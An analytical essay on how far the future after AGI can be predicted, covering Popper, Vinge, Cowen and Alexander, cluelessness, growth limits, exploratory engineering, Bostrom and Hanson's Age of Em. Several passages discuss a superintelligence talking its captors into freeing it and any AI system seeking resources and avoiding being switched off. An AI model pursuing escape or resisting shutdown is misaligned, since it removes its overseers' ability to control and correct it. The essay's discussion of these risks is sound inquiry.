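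Deutsch's argument seems to go too far in implying that Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities of an intelligence explosion are worthless, because people can score forecasts of AI results even when those results depend on new research. A forecaster who beat the others year after year would have some information about the growth of knowledge, even if they couldn't give an explanation that Deutsch would accept. His objection is more persuasive for a claim about the year 2500, since nobody has a record of getting such claims right.

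Deutsch's own examples also don't fit his distinction neatly. He praises a book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, because it explained why the system could not last. He recalls the prediction as being only five years out, but the Soviet Union was dissolved in 1991, seven years after that date. New ideas surely influenced how the Soviet Union ended, but Deutsch still counts the prediction as good explanatory reasoning. Walker also reminded him of a passage in his own book about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put a number of years on it, it was a prophecy and a mistake, and that he was entitled to say only that no known law of biology limits how long people can live.

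### What the argument leaves standing

In the same preface, Popper wrote that his argument is compatible with predicting that certain developments will take place "under certain conditions". He added that it applies to historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

The argument does not rule out conditional claims. McDonough suggests that an economist could say fairly confidently how a precisely specified tax cut would affect growth over the next twelve months, though not over fifty years. Popper thought that most predictions in natural science are conditional too, and that predictions of eclipses are the exception. Many of the claims scenario writers make about AI have the same form, such as "if two states race, each will spend less time testing its systems". Researchers can look for evidence about this claim in earlier arms races without knowing whether an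 AI race will happen. But AGI might change conditions so much that an AI race would not resemble the earlier ones.

Claims about limits also survive this argument. If present physics is right, no invention of the next thousand years will send a signal faster than light, and we can say so without foreseeing what those inventions will be. Exploratory engineering, which works out from known physics what could be built, relies on claims of this kind. Present physics may be wrong, though, and some limits are evidently safer to rely on than others. Zender recalls that in 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, the physicist Albert Michelson declared that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered. Those theories overturned a lot of physics, but physicists kept the conservation of energy by counting mass as a form of energy.

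Finally, some events don't depend on new knowledge. A nuclear war could start tomorrow with existing weapons. If AI research stopped today, companies would still spend years adopting existing systems, and a forecaster could predict some of the results by watching the first to adopt them. The argument is therefore weakest against forecasts of how current AI will spread and strongest against descriptions of distant societies, whose members will have had centuries to change their minds.

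### Vinge's wall and the chess player

Popper's reason for doubting such foresight was that people will know more later. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, doubted that anyone can see past superintelligence because the minds making the discoveries will be greater than human ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". The speed of such minds is a smaller part of the problem than their greater intelligence. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

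Vinge still made predictions about the singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he thought human extinction was one possible result. He also argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence safely locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that over those years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, though he did not predict what the advice would be.

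Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have turned this kind of reasoning into a general reply to Vinge, using chess. A beginner cannot predict a world champion's every move, since anyone who could would be able to play as well as the champion, but the beginner can still predict who will win. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the moves harder to understand. Being less intelligent than someone therefore does not prevent a person from predicting what they will achieve.

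The chess comparison works only because everybody knows what the champion wants. The rules define winning, and spectators assume that both players are trying to win. If the champion is playing her six-year-old daughter and wants the child to enjoy the game, the difference in ratings is a poor guide to who will win. Observers likewise could predict little from a superintelligence's ability unless they knew its goals. The chess reply supports only the conditional claim that if the system wants some result, and the result is possible, it will probably get it. Vinge's prisoner story has the same limitation, because it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave.

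Very different goals call for similar means, which fills some of the gap. An AI system would need energy and materials for almost anything it might want to do on a large scale, and it could not do much after somebody had switched it off. This helps predict what such a system would try to acquire, but not what it would do afterwards. The predictions also depend on the system having large-scale goals, which people can dispute.

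Chess differs from the world in two other ways. Ratings summarise a long record of games, but there is no record of humans competing against a superintelligence. Chess also has fixed pieces and rules, whereas much of a superintelligence's advantage might come from finding possibilities that nobody knew existed. Still, the reply supports one important conclusion about what lies beyond Vinge's wall. If a superintelligence and the human race had incompatible goals, humans should not expect to prevail, even if they could not say how they would lose. That is reason to worry about the system's goals, but it is far too little to describe the year 2500.

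### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen uses a similar uncertainty to argue for going ahead with AI. He observes that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, and Cowen also connects it with the Wars of Religion. He thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but nobody is good at predicting even the medium term. He therefore declines to argue on their terms with people who predict that AI is quite likely to wipe out humanity. He thinks the correct response is "radical agnosticism", the view that all specific scenarios, including that one, are pretty unlikely.

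Cowen also has a psychological explanation for pessimism about AI. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so people can describe a catastrophe in a word ("boom!") but struggle to describe how the parts of a working future would fit together. They therefore become more pessimistic the longer they speculate. Deutsch similarly thinks that trying to know the unknowable creates a bias towards pessimism. Cowen ends by recommending that society "take the plunge".

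Cowen's essay first appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution (MR), and Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

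Alexander then tries several ways of making Cowen's argument work. One uses a base rate. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everybody. He counters with a different base rate. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one, and by his account it wiped out its predecessor every time. Both comparisons are loose, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

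Counting scenarios is not a reliable way to estimate the probability of extinction. The aliens might instead want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus. If extinction is one of a hundred scenarios, this method gives it a 1% chance, but anyone could halve that figure by inventing another hundred harmless scenarios. Alexander also rejects the rule that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%.

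Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better than counting stories. He says that somebody who knows nothing about the question "are bloxors greeblic?" should answer 50%. But if every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plonkish or drab, somebody equally ignorant about all three would give each 50%, for a total of 150%. The answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, as it did with the starship. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't justify the low number that Cowen seems to have in mind, or any other particular number.

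Cowen makes a good point about detailed stories when he mocks the "nine-part argument" for AI catastrophe. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has only a 13% chance. A reader who finds every step plausible may give the conclusion a much higher probability. A single detailed story therefore deserves less weight when less is known about how AI will develop, however well it is told.

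The same arithmetic does not make extinction unlikely, because many different stories could end in it. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance, give a 26% chance that at least one of them happens. A good outcome could also come about in many ways. Uncertainty therefore makes both *AI 2027* and any equally detailed story of abundance improbable as written, but it does not settle how likely disaster is compared with prosperity. Alexander is right that somebody has to argue for particular probabilities.

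Alexander's attempts to interpret Cowen leave out what may be the better part of Cowen's case. Cowen thinks the relative calm most living Americans have known is ending whatever happens with AI, so a cautious society has no "ongoing stasis" to choose. He also thinks slowing down would have drawbacks, perhaps including losing the lead to China, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. These are serious considerations, but they are forecasts, as is his view that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. *Thinking about Life with AI*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, likewise calls Cowen's claim that AI is very likely to overturn most of our existing arrangements "a bold prediction". Having made such broad forecasts, he can't dismiss other people's merely because the future is uncertain. In practice he is less agnostic than his slogan suggests, since he supports work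 on aligning AI with human aims and has helped to fund it.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Philosophers have developed a more careful argument from uncertainty, which applies to hopes as well as fears and gives no support to people who want to press ahead. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways in which people can be clueless about the consequences of their actions. In the simpler case, helping somebody across a road may delay a driver by a few seconds, change which child that driver later conceives, and so alter all of later history. But there is no more reason to expect the change to be bad than good, so it seems fair to ignore it. Greaves calls the harder case complex cluelessness. Here there are reasons to expect the unforeseen consequences of one action to be systematically better than those of another, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.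 For instance, research on AI safety might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI companies complacent.

What Anthony DiGiovanni calls "unawareness" is a major source of such cases. People can describe some outcomes only very coarsely, and other outcomes have never occurred to anybody. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers an enormous range of worlds, some much worse than others. A single new idea can reverse the case for an action. For instance, somebody who had never thought about how to align AI with human values might have wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, to prevent other disasters.

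In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) builds on this with an argument about people who want to do the most good impartially, counting everyone affected, however distant. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, they need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences across the cosmos, would rank A higher. If their grasp of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. DiGiovanni thinks it is too coarse for every pair of actions, and concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

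Outcomes missing from a list could change whether A or B is better. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 90%, and A is better than B by an average of 10 units across them. The other 10%, itself a guess, covers everything missing from the list, where A is better by an unknown average of x units. A's overall advantage is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1x, or 9 + 0.1x. If x is zero, A is better by 9 units, but if x is below −90, B is better. Nobody can say whether x could plausibly be that low, because it is an average over outcomes that nobody has described.

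Adding a category for "everything else" is therefore only a partial solution. It works well in a timeline, where "later or never" takes up the remaining probability and a forecaster doesn't need to know what "never" would be like. Somebody comparing actions also has to say how good or bad the unlisted outcomes are. People often propose that the unknown benefits and harms cancel out, which sets x at zero. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the benefits or the harms are larger is different from knowing that they are equal. The ideas people have had so far may also be a biased sample, since people tend to notice the ideas that interest them.

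Another response is to use a range of values instead of one. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) calculates expected value under every plausible way of filling in the gaps. If one action has higher expected value than another under all of them, it is better, but if each does better under some, the two are incomparable. Ranges are practical for narrower questions, such as whether to take precautions against an intelligence explosion, where probabilities of 20% and 50% often lead to the same decision. DiGiovanni argues that for total welfare across the cosmos, the ranges are so wide that no action ever does better under every way of filling in the gaps. Critics answer that disliking to commit to a number is a fact about psychology, not an objection to using one. DiGiovanni replies that the problem is having no reason to pick one number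 over many others, however comfortable anyone feels about picking one.

People can be forced to choose between actions without being able to compare them. Somebody who has to pick one of two sealed boxes will pick one without gaining any reason to think it holds more money. So the most natural reply to the argument, that people must do something and that doing nothing is also a choice, doesn't show that actions are always comparable, as several writers conclude. DiGiovanni adds that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, which unawareness doesn't affect. People who accepted the argument could therefore still decide what to do, but a charity that had chosen AI safety because of its expected effect on the next million years would lose its reason for that choice.

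*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques, disputes the standard itself. If the question is what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, people may be able to reach that verdict indirectly, without adding up the consequences themselves, as a patient does when they trust a doctor's opinion without understanding the disease. The difficulty for impartial altruists is finding a comparable source to trust. DiGiovanni doubts that their intuitions can serve as one, because nobody has direct evidence that such intuitions track total consequences across the cosmos.

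Which step of the argument someone rejects affects what they should do next. A person who sets aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably work on problems with nearer and clearer effects. A person who insists on a best guess about everything should take the stranger considerations into account. Someone else may conclude that saving money is best until the situation is clearer, if they can explain why saving doesn't face the same problem.

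Perhaps the strongest objection is that every decision involves some unawareness of what could happen. People choosing a job or a house can't list every outcome either, and nobody thinks this leaves them without reasons for their choice. DiGiovanni answers that they understand how jobs and houses work, or have seen similar choices turn out well, and that impartial altruists have neither advantage. On this view, the point at which unawareness leaves people without reasons lies somewhere between choosing a house and improving the cosmos. Plans for the arrival of AGI also fall within that range. A health ministry that wants hospitals to keep running when AI systems fail can list most of what might go wrong, and it has dealt with power cuts before. A foundation that wants AGI to go well for everyone who will ever live has much less knowledge or experience to draw on.

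## What can be said about a world centuries ahead

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a traveller. It may be impossible to say where she will be an hour into her journey, but after five hours she will have arrived. Likewise, astronomers know more about the Sun's next few billion years than anyone knows about the next ten years of politics.

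How well someone can support a claim about the far future depends mostly on the kind of claim. The table ranks four kinds from best to worst supported.

| Kind of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | "The economy cannot grow 2% a year for 10,000 years." | Is the physics well established, and does the conclusion survive large errors in the numbers? |
| Engineering possibility | "Machines could take Mercury apart to build solar collectors." | Does every part of the design obey known physics, and is there a way to build it? |
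| Broad path | "Humanity will not stay near its present level of technology for 100,000 years." | Can anyone describe a believable mechanism that would make it false? |
| Way of life | "Most workers will live in a few hot, crowded cities." | Does it survive a change in one assumption about technology, law or what people want? |

The ranking reflects how much each claim depends on what people will learn and choose. The speed of light stays the same whatever people choose. A machine design only needs to be workable, whether or not anyone builds it. A claim about which path humanity takes depends on what people do, and a claim about how they live also depends on how they respond to one another.

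### Growth and the atoms in the galaxy

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year throughout living memory. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky works out how long that could last. He assumes growth of 2% a year, about the recent rate in the richest economies, which doubles output every 35 years. After 8,200 years, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times today's.

The Milky Way contains fewer atoms than that. Karnofsky gets about 5 × 10^69 by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Nobody could travel far beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without going faster than light. The economy would therefore have to produce several times today's world output for each atom within reach.

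The numbers are rough, but even if the galaxy had a million times as many atoms, growth at 2% could continue for only about 700 years more. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use would reach a limit sooner. If it grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the entire output of the Sun within 1,400 years, and of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

Some readers objected that value doesn't have to use up matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would pass this total after about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds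 in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only about a century.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to become 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible. Someone could discover an experience that people value far more than anything we can imagine today. But the only reason to expect 2% growth to last 10,000 years is that it is the current trend, which is only a couple of hundred years old.

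The calculation supports a fairly firm prediction that growth at today's rate will end within roughly 10,000 years, but it doesn't show exactly when or why. Karnofsky says it could end in stagnation, in which growth fades; explosion, in which growth speeds up until it reaches the limits; or collapse. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits in at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in at most 20. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely of the three because growth has accelerated over the long run of history. This view extrapolates from a trend and isn't supported by the number of atoms in the galaxy.

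We also can't infer much about the year 2500 from the limit. By then, 2% annual growth would have multiplied the economy by about 12,000, far less than 10^70. Slower growth could last far longer. *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2% for 8,200 years looks unfeasible but explores a "simmer" scenario. At 0.1% a year, the economy would take more than 160,000 years to grow by a factor of 10^70.

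Some people responded to the argument with, roughly, "Call me in a few thousand years." In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the present rate of growth has only just started. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats steady growth as humanity's normal condition, but it doesn't help someone planning for the next fifty years.

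### Rockets, satellites and probes

Exploratory engineering uses the same physics that sets limits on technology to work out what could be done within those limits. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) defines it as finding techniques that are compatible with known physics and that human scientists could plausibly reach. The engineer Eric Drexler, who applied the method to nanotechnology, uses it to find a lower bound on what future technology can do (Futurismic, *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, 2009). It is a lower bound because later engineers can use a design found this way or replace it with something better.

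Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the standard example. In 1903 he argued that a rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation says that the speed a rocket gains is v × ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With modern figures, burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much full as empty. Gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, would need a ratio of more than 70,000. (Both figures ignore air resistance and the time the rocket spends fighting gravity.)

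In 1903 Tsiolkovsky claimed only that a liquid-fuelled rocket would work, so he could leave the problems of building one to engineers, who understood the physics but lacked the metalworking and the experience to build large vehicles. A rocket first reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). A reader who concluded that solid fuel would never work would have been wrong, because in 1961 NASA put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that burned only solid fuel, though of a much better kind than gunpowder.

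Arthur C. Clarke's satellites are Epoch AI's other example. Clarke proposed placing three of them above the equator, at the height where an orbit takes one day, so that each would stay over the same spot. Together they could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost anywhere on Earth. Epoch AI puts Clarke about 19 years ahead of the technology. He was right about the orbit but wrong to picture the relays as crewed space stations.

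Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is far more ambitious. They wanted to know why we see no sign of aliens, and set out to show that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task that can be done at all. Living things copy themselves, so the first assumption allows for self-copying machines. The second means that a project's size is not in itself an obstacle.

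Armstrong and Sandberg propose to get energy for the probes by taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They use the power to mine rock, launch it and turn it into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Five years later these collectors beam more power back to Mercury, so the machines can mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the solar energy reaches Mercury in usable form, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that half the planet can be made into collectors. On these figures Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of it is removed in the last four. Changing the figures makes little difference as long as each round of collectors supplies enough energy to build a bigger one.

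The launch takes much less time. Each probe carries a 30-gram "replicator", which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from local materials. The rest of the probe is mostly fuel for slowing down. In the slowest case, each probe weighs 15 tonnes, travels at 80% of the speed of light and brakes using nuclear fusion. Launching two towards each of 762 million galaxies would use six hours of the Sun's output.

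The weight of the replicator is a bold guess, based partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg also give a cautious upper figure of 500 tonnes, from a design published in 1980. With replicators that heavy, six hours becomes 11,400 years. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because the journeys last billions of years, but it would invalidate a claim about what humanity could do by 2500. They also set aside whether anybody would want to do it, and say they don't expect events to go this way.

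Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing something to be compatible with physics is much easier than showing that people could plausibly get there. Drexler's nanotechnology, in which machines build things atom by atom, has the same weakness. Richard Jones, a physicist, concludes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's proposals don't obviously break any physical law but still face difficulties. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *My Critique Of Drexler* that the method reveals little about how fast technology will advance, since Drexler's conclusions would be just as true if progress continued steadily for a few more centuries, or slowed tenfold and continued for millennia. Hanson guessed that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away, and accused Drexler of giving no argument for expecting it suddenly.

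Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It gives no date. Bostrom argues that even if one route is neglected, tools developed for other purposes will in time make it easy. The conjecture could be false, because some technologies may be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people try, and others may never interest anyone. Even if it is true, people could have a capability, such as knowing how to dismantle Mercury, and decide not to use it.

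### Adding AI to the calculation

One person who replied to Hanson's post accepted his estimate of centuries if humans did the work, but thought machine intelligence could make it much shorter. Many forecasts now rely on this idea. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a year or two after there is a vast population of superhuman AI agents, they will probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI observes that people have thought a lot about how capable the AIs might be, but hardly at all about how difficult such spacecraft would be to build.

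It proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

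Anyone who doubts the answer can vary an assumption and see how the answer changes. If AIs that think a hundred times faster than people still need thirty years to develop the probe, the delay must come from something other than thinking, perhaps experiments that can't be hurried.

One of three objections Epoch AI discusses is that people have already done this work. It answers that most of them estimate economic growth, which is a poor guide to when any particular technology arrives. We could know that world output had grown a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone had reached the stars or learned to upload a brain. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but perhaps not that factories can. Earlier exploratory engineers came closer, but they didn't include assumptions about AI.

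Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing Tsiolkovsky and Clarke and claiming that futurists' general record is not so bad. It admits that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. This gap is serious because two successes show that exploratory engineering can work, but nobody can say how often it does without knowing the number of failures. Epoch AI's better reply is that exploratory engineering is easier than forecasting, since the engineer has to find a plausible way to build something, not predict the year somebody will build it.

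Other critics say that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to model, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too, even if we have no idea how they would do it. Showing that the expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't settle whether smarter ones would, but both sides would then know what they disagree about. The argument also covers only what the AIs could do, not whether anyone would let them try. Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to build nanobots or surround the Sun with collectors.

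Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the kind of study it wants. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its energy supply. The analysis is based on energy payback time, which is how long a system must run to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy powered by such panels can't grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to build more of them.

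Today's large silicon installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mostly because they are built to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. With present methods of making the materials, this system would generate the energy used to build it in about 10 days. At the lowest energy use that thermodynamics allows, it would take about three days.

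A payback time of 10 days would let the energy supply double in about a week if nothing else slowed growth. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the smelters and factories, which raises the doubling time to 13 days. Adding the delays in making and starting everything up raises it to 16. Even if each step in the supply chain involved 12 days of waiting, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month across all of Binder's designs.

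Growth at that speed would run into limits within months. By Binder's figures, covering all the land on Earth with these panels would supply about 330 times the power the world uses now. Starting from today's level, power use would reach that limit in fewer than nine doublings, or less than five months. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out much earlier, although Binder thinks engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium.

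The design also depends on solar cells that no company makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder leaves out computer chips, robots and vehicles, whose long supply chains are harder to work out from basic physics and could slow growth. The result is therefore a ceiling on growth set by energy alone. It shows that a shortage of energy need not prevent an economy from doubling every 16 days, but not that an economy would grow that fast.

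Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious estimate from US government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If robots replaced all the workers and nothing else about production changed, physical output could double roughly once a year. This estimate deserves more trust than the one about plastic film because these methods of production have already worked at full scale. Binder also argues that governments couldn't hold back such an economy for long, because somewhere "someone would say yes", but this is a political claim that records of industrial purchases can't support. A comment posted with a Forethought podcast interview similarly objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

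### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In extinction, humans die out and nothing meaningful replaces or continues them. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state. In posthumanity, technology or economic growth changes the human condition radically, for example by greatly lengthening lives or by copying minds into computers.

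The probability of each family of scenarios changes as the period gets longer. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise. The chance that humanity has become posthuman at some point also rises, although a posthuman civilisation might later fall back. Recurrent collapse becomes less likely, because each cycle brings another chance that humanity will die out or become posthuman. If the combined chance of those two outcomes were 5% per cycle, the pattern would have about an 8% chance of lasting 50 cycles. It could last indefinitely only if that combined chance shrank towards zero quickly enough.

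Technology would stay at a plateau only if something kept it from advancing. Bostrom doesn't think physics will, since known laws seem to permit posthuman technologies. If people could divide the problem into steps and solve them one by one, difficulty alone would only delay them. Some technologies may be too complicated to develop by trial and error, but this would have to be true of every route to a posthuman condition, through biology, nanotechnology and AI. People could also decide to stop, but they would have to stop everywhere, for tens of thousands of years, without using methods such as worldwide mind control, which would themselves transform the human condition. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might be able to enforce this. Such a system would be a case of lock-in, and it would make the future more predictable by making it harder to change.

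The four families cover nearly everything, so a prediction that one of them will come true is almost certainly right but tells us very little. It is harder to say which one. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees put its chance of surviving the 21st century at no better than 50%. Rees, however, was writing about "our present civilisation", which could collapse without humanity going extinct. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar cases, and Bostrom adds that scholars who find the danger severe may be more likely to write books about it.

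Posthumanity is also too broad to guide anyone's choices. It includes a world of long and happy lives and a world in which one ruler owns a trillion copied minds, and most people would care more about that difference than about whether either world counts as posthuman. The category becomes hard to apply if AI systems kill everyone and then build their own civilisation. Humans would be extinct, but whether something has meaningfully replaced them depends on what those systems are like and what the reader values.

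Even so, the division is useful against the common assumption that the distant future will be the present with better gadgets, which amounts to a plateau. Under Bostrom's argument, people who assume this have to explain what would stop technology from going further and keep it stopped. That is easy enough to explain for a plateau of 50 years, very hard for one of 100,000, and somewhere in between for one that lasts until 2500. A person who expects a plateau until 2500 could reasonably point to a treaty, a war or a long run of disappointing research.

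### Wages, cities and lifespans in *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson (2016) went much further in describing how people might live. *The Age of Em* starts from one technology, the brain emulation or "em", which engineers would make by scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of its cells on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would think and behave as the original person did. Hanson assumes that ems are the first cheap kind of human-level AI, then applies standard theories from physics, computer science and economics to work out what would follow.

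Because ems are easy to copy, their wages would fall until they barely covered the computers that run them. Suppose the computer for one em costs a dollar an hour, and employers pay ems five dollars an hour. Anyone who owns a computer can copy a skilled em in minutes, offer its work for four dollars and still make a profit. Others will then offer three, and the price will keep falling. Thomas Malthus similarly expected the human population to grow until wages fell to subsistence. According to the economics site Econlib, his model was a colossal failure for biological humans but finally applies once people can copy minds like software. Ordinary humans could not compete at such wages and would all have to retire. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that humans as a group would nevertheless be rich and quickly get richer.

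Hanson expects ems to live in a few very dense cities because they think so fast. They would typically run at a thousand times human speed, so the roughly 28 thousandths of a second a signal takes to cross the Atlantic by cable would feel to them like 28 seconds. Talking with a colleague across the ocean would be frustratingly slow, while a colleague across town would seem to answer almost at once. Workers already crowd into cities to be near one another, and ems would have a much stronger reason to do so. Hanson expects these cities to be hot because the computers give off so much heat, and he expects the rest of the Earth to be left to humans for a while.

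How long an em lives depends on the cost of running it. An employer who needs a task done can copy a trained em, let it work for a few hours and then end or retire it, which is cheaper than paying to run it afterwards. Hanson thinks most ems would be short-lived copies of this kind. The rest might have useful careers of about a subjective century, which would take about five weeks at a thousand times human speed.

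Each of these steps is ordinary reasoning about costs, which makes the book unusually easy to criticise. One criticism, from a review on the blog Bayesian Investor also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), is that it is unclear how close to subsistence wages would be. Ems could limit competition to some extent, so their wages might be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and economic theory doesn't settle which. An em earning 50% above subsistence would live very differently from one earning 1% above it, because it would have a third of its income to spare and could save or take an afternoon off.

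In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016), the economist Bryan Caplan criticizes Hanson's account of how ems (emulated human minds) would live. Hanson often argues that because humans do something in a certain situation, ems will do it too. Caplan objects that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. He expects them to choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of Hanson's detail roughly the opposite of the truth. He also calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion, and complains that biological humans get only about 2% of the book.

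Hanson also expects heavy selection, with most ems copied from the best few hundred humans, so the disagreement is about what those few hundred would be like. Plenty of outstanding scientists and surgeons have families, hobbies and a faith, and nobody knows whether these help or hinder their work. An em society would presumably find out by trying ems with and without them, and the result might differ between jobs.

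Scott Alexander recommended Hanson's book but disagreed about how likely its scenario was. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he claims expertise in the book on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, and less on how likely that is. This is a proper defence of a conditional claim, but the book's usefulness still depends on a condition that now looks unlikely. Developers trained the strongest AI systems of 2026 on text and other data rather than making them by scanning brains.

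Some of Hanson's conclusions don't depend on ems, though. The argument about wages requires only that people can copy capable workers cheaply, which they can do with any AI that runs on ordinary computers. Binder reasons similarly about robots. A $30,000 machine that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The argument about cities would apply to any fast minds that needed to talk to one another constantly. What Hanson writes about ems' love lives, religion and ageing depends on their having human brains, so there is little reason to expect the same of other AI systems.

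### Whether today's laws would survive

Hanson's retired humans stay rich only if ems, or whoever governs them, continue to respect what humans own. The ems' wages could also change by law. If a government limited how many copies anyone could make, competition would no longer push wages down to the cost of the computer. Economists can work out what follows from a set of rules, but they need another source for the rules themselves.

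People who describe life after AGI often assume, without noticing, that the laws of their own time will still apply. A campaigner against factory farming might predict that AGI will make cultivated meat cheaper than beef, and then worry that existing bans will keep it out of the shops. This assumes that AGI will revolutionize biology but leave the farm lobby and legislatures as they were in 2026. AGI could also run campaigns, advise ministers and draft bills, so the politics of meat would change too. An investor who expects shares in an AI company to be worth a galaxy one day similarly assumes that some court will still be willing and able to enforce the claim.

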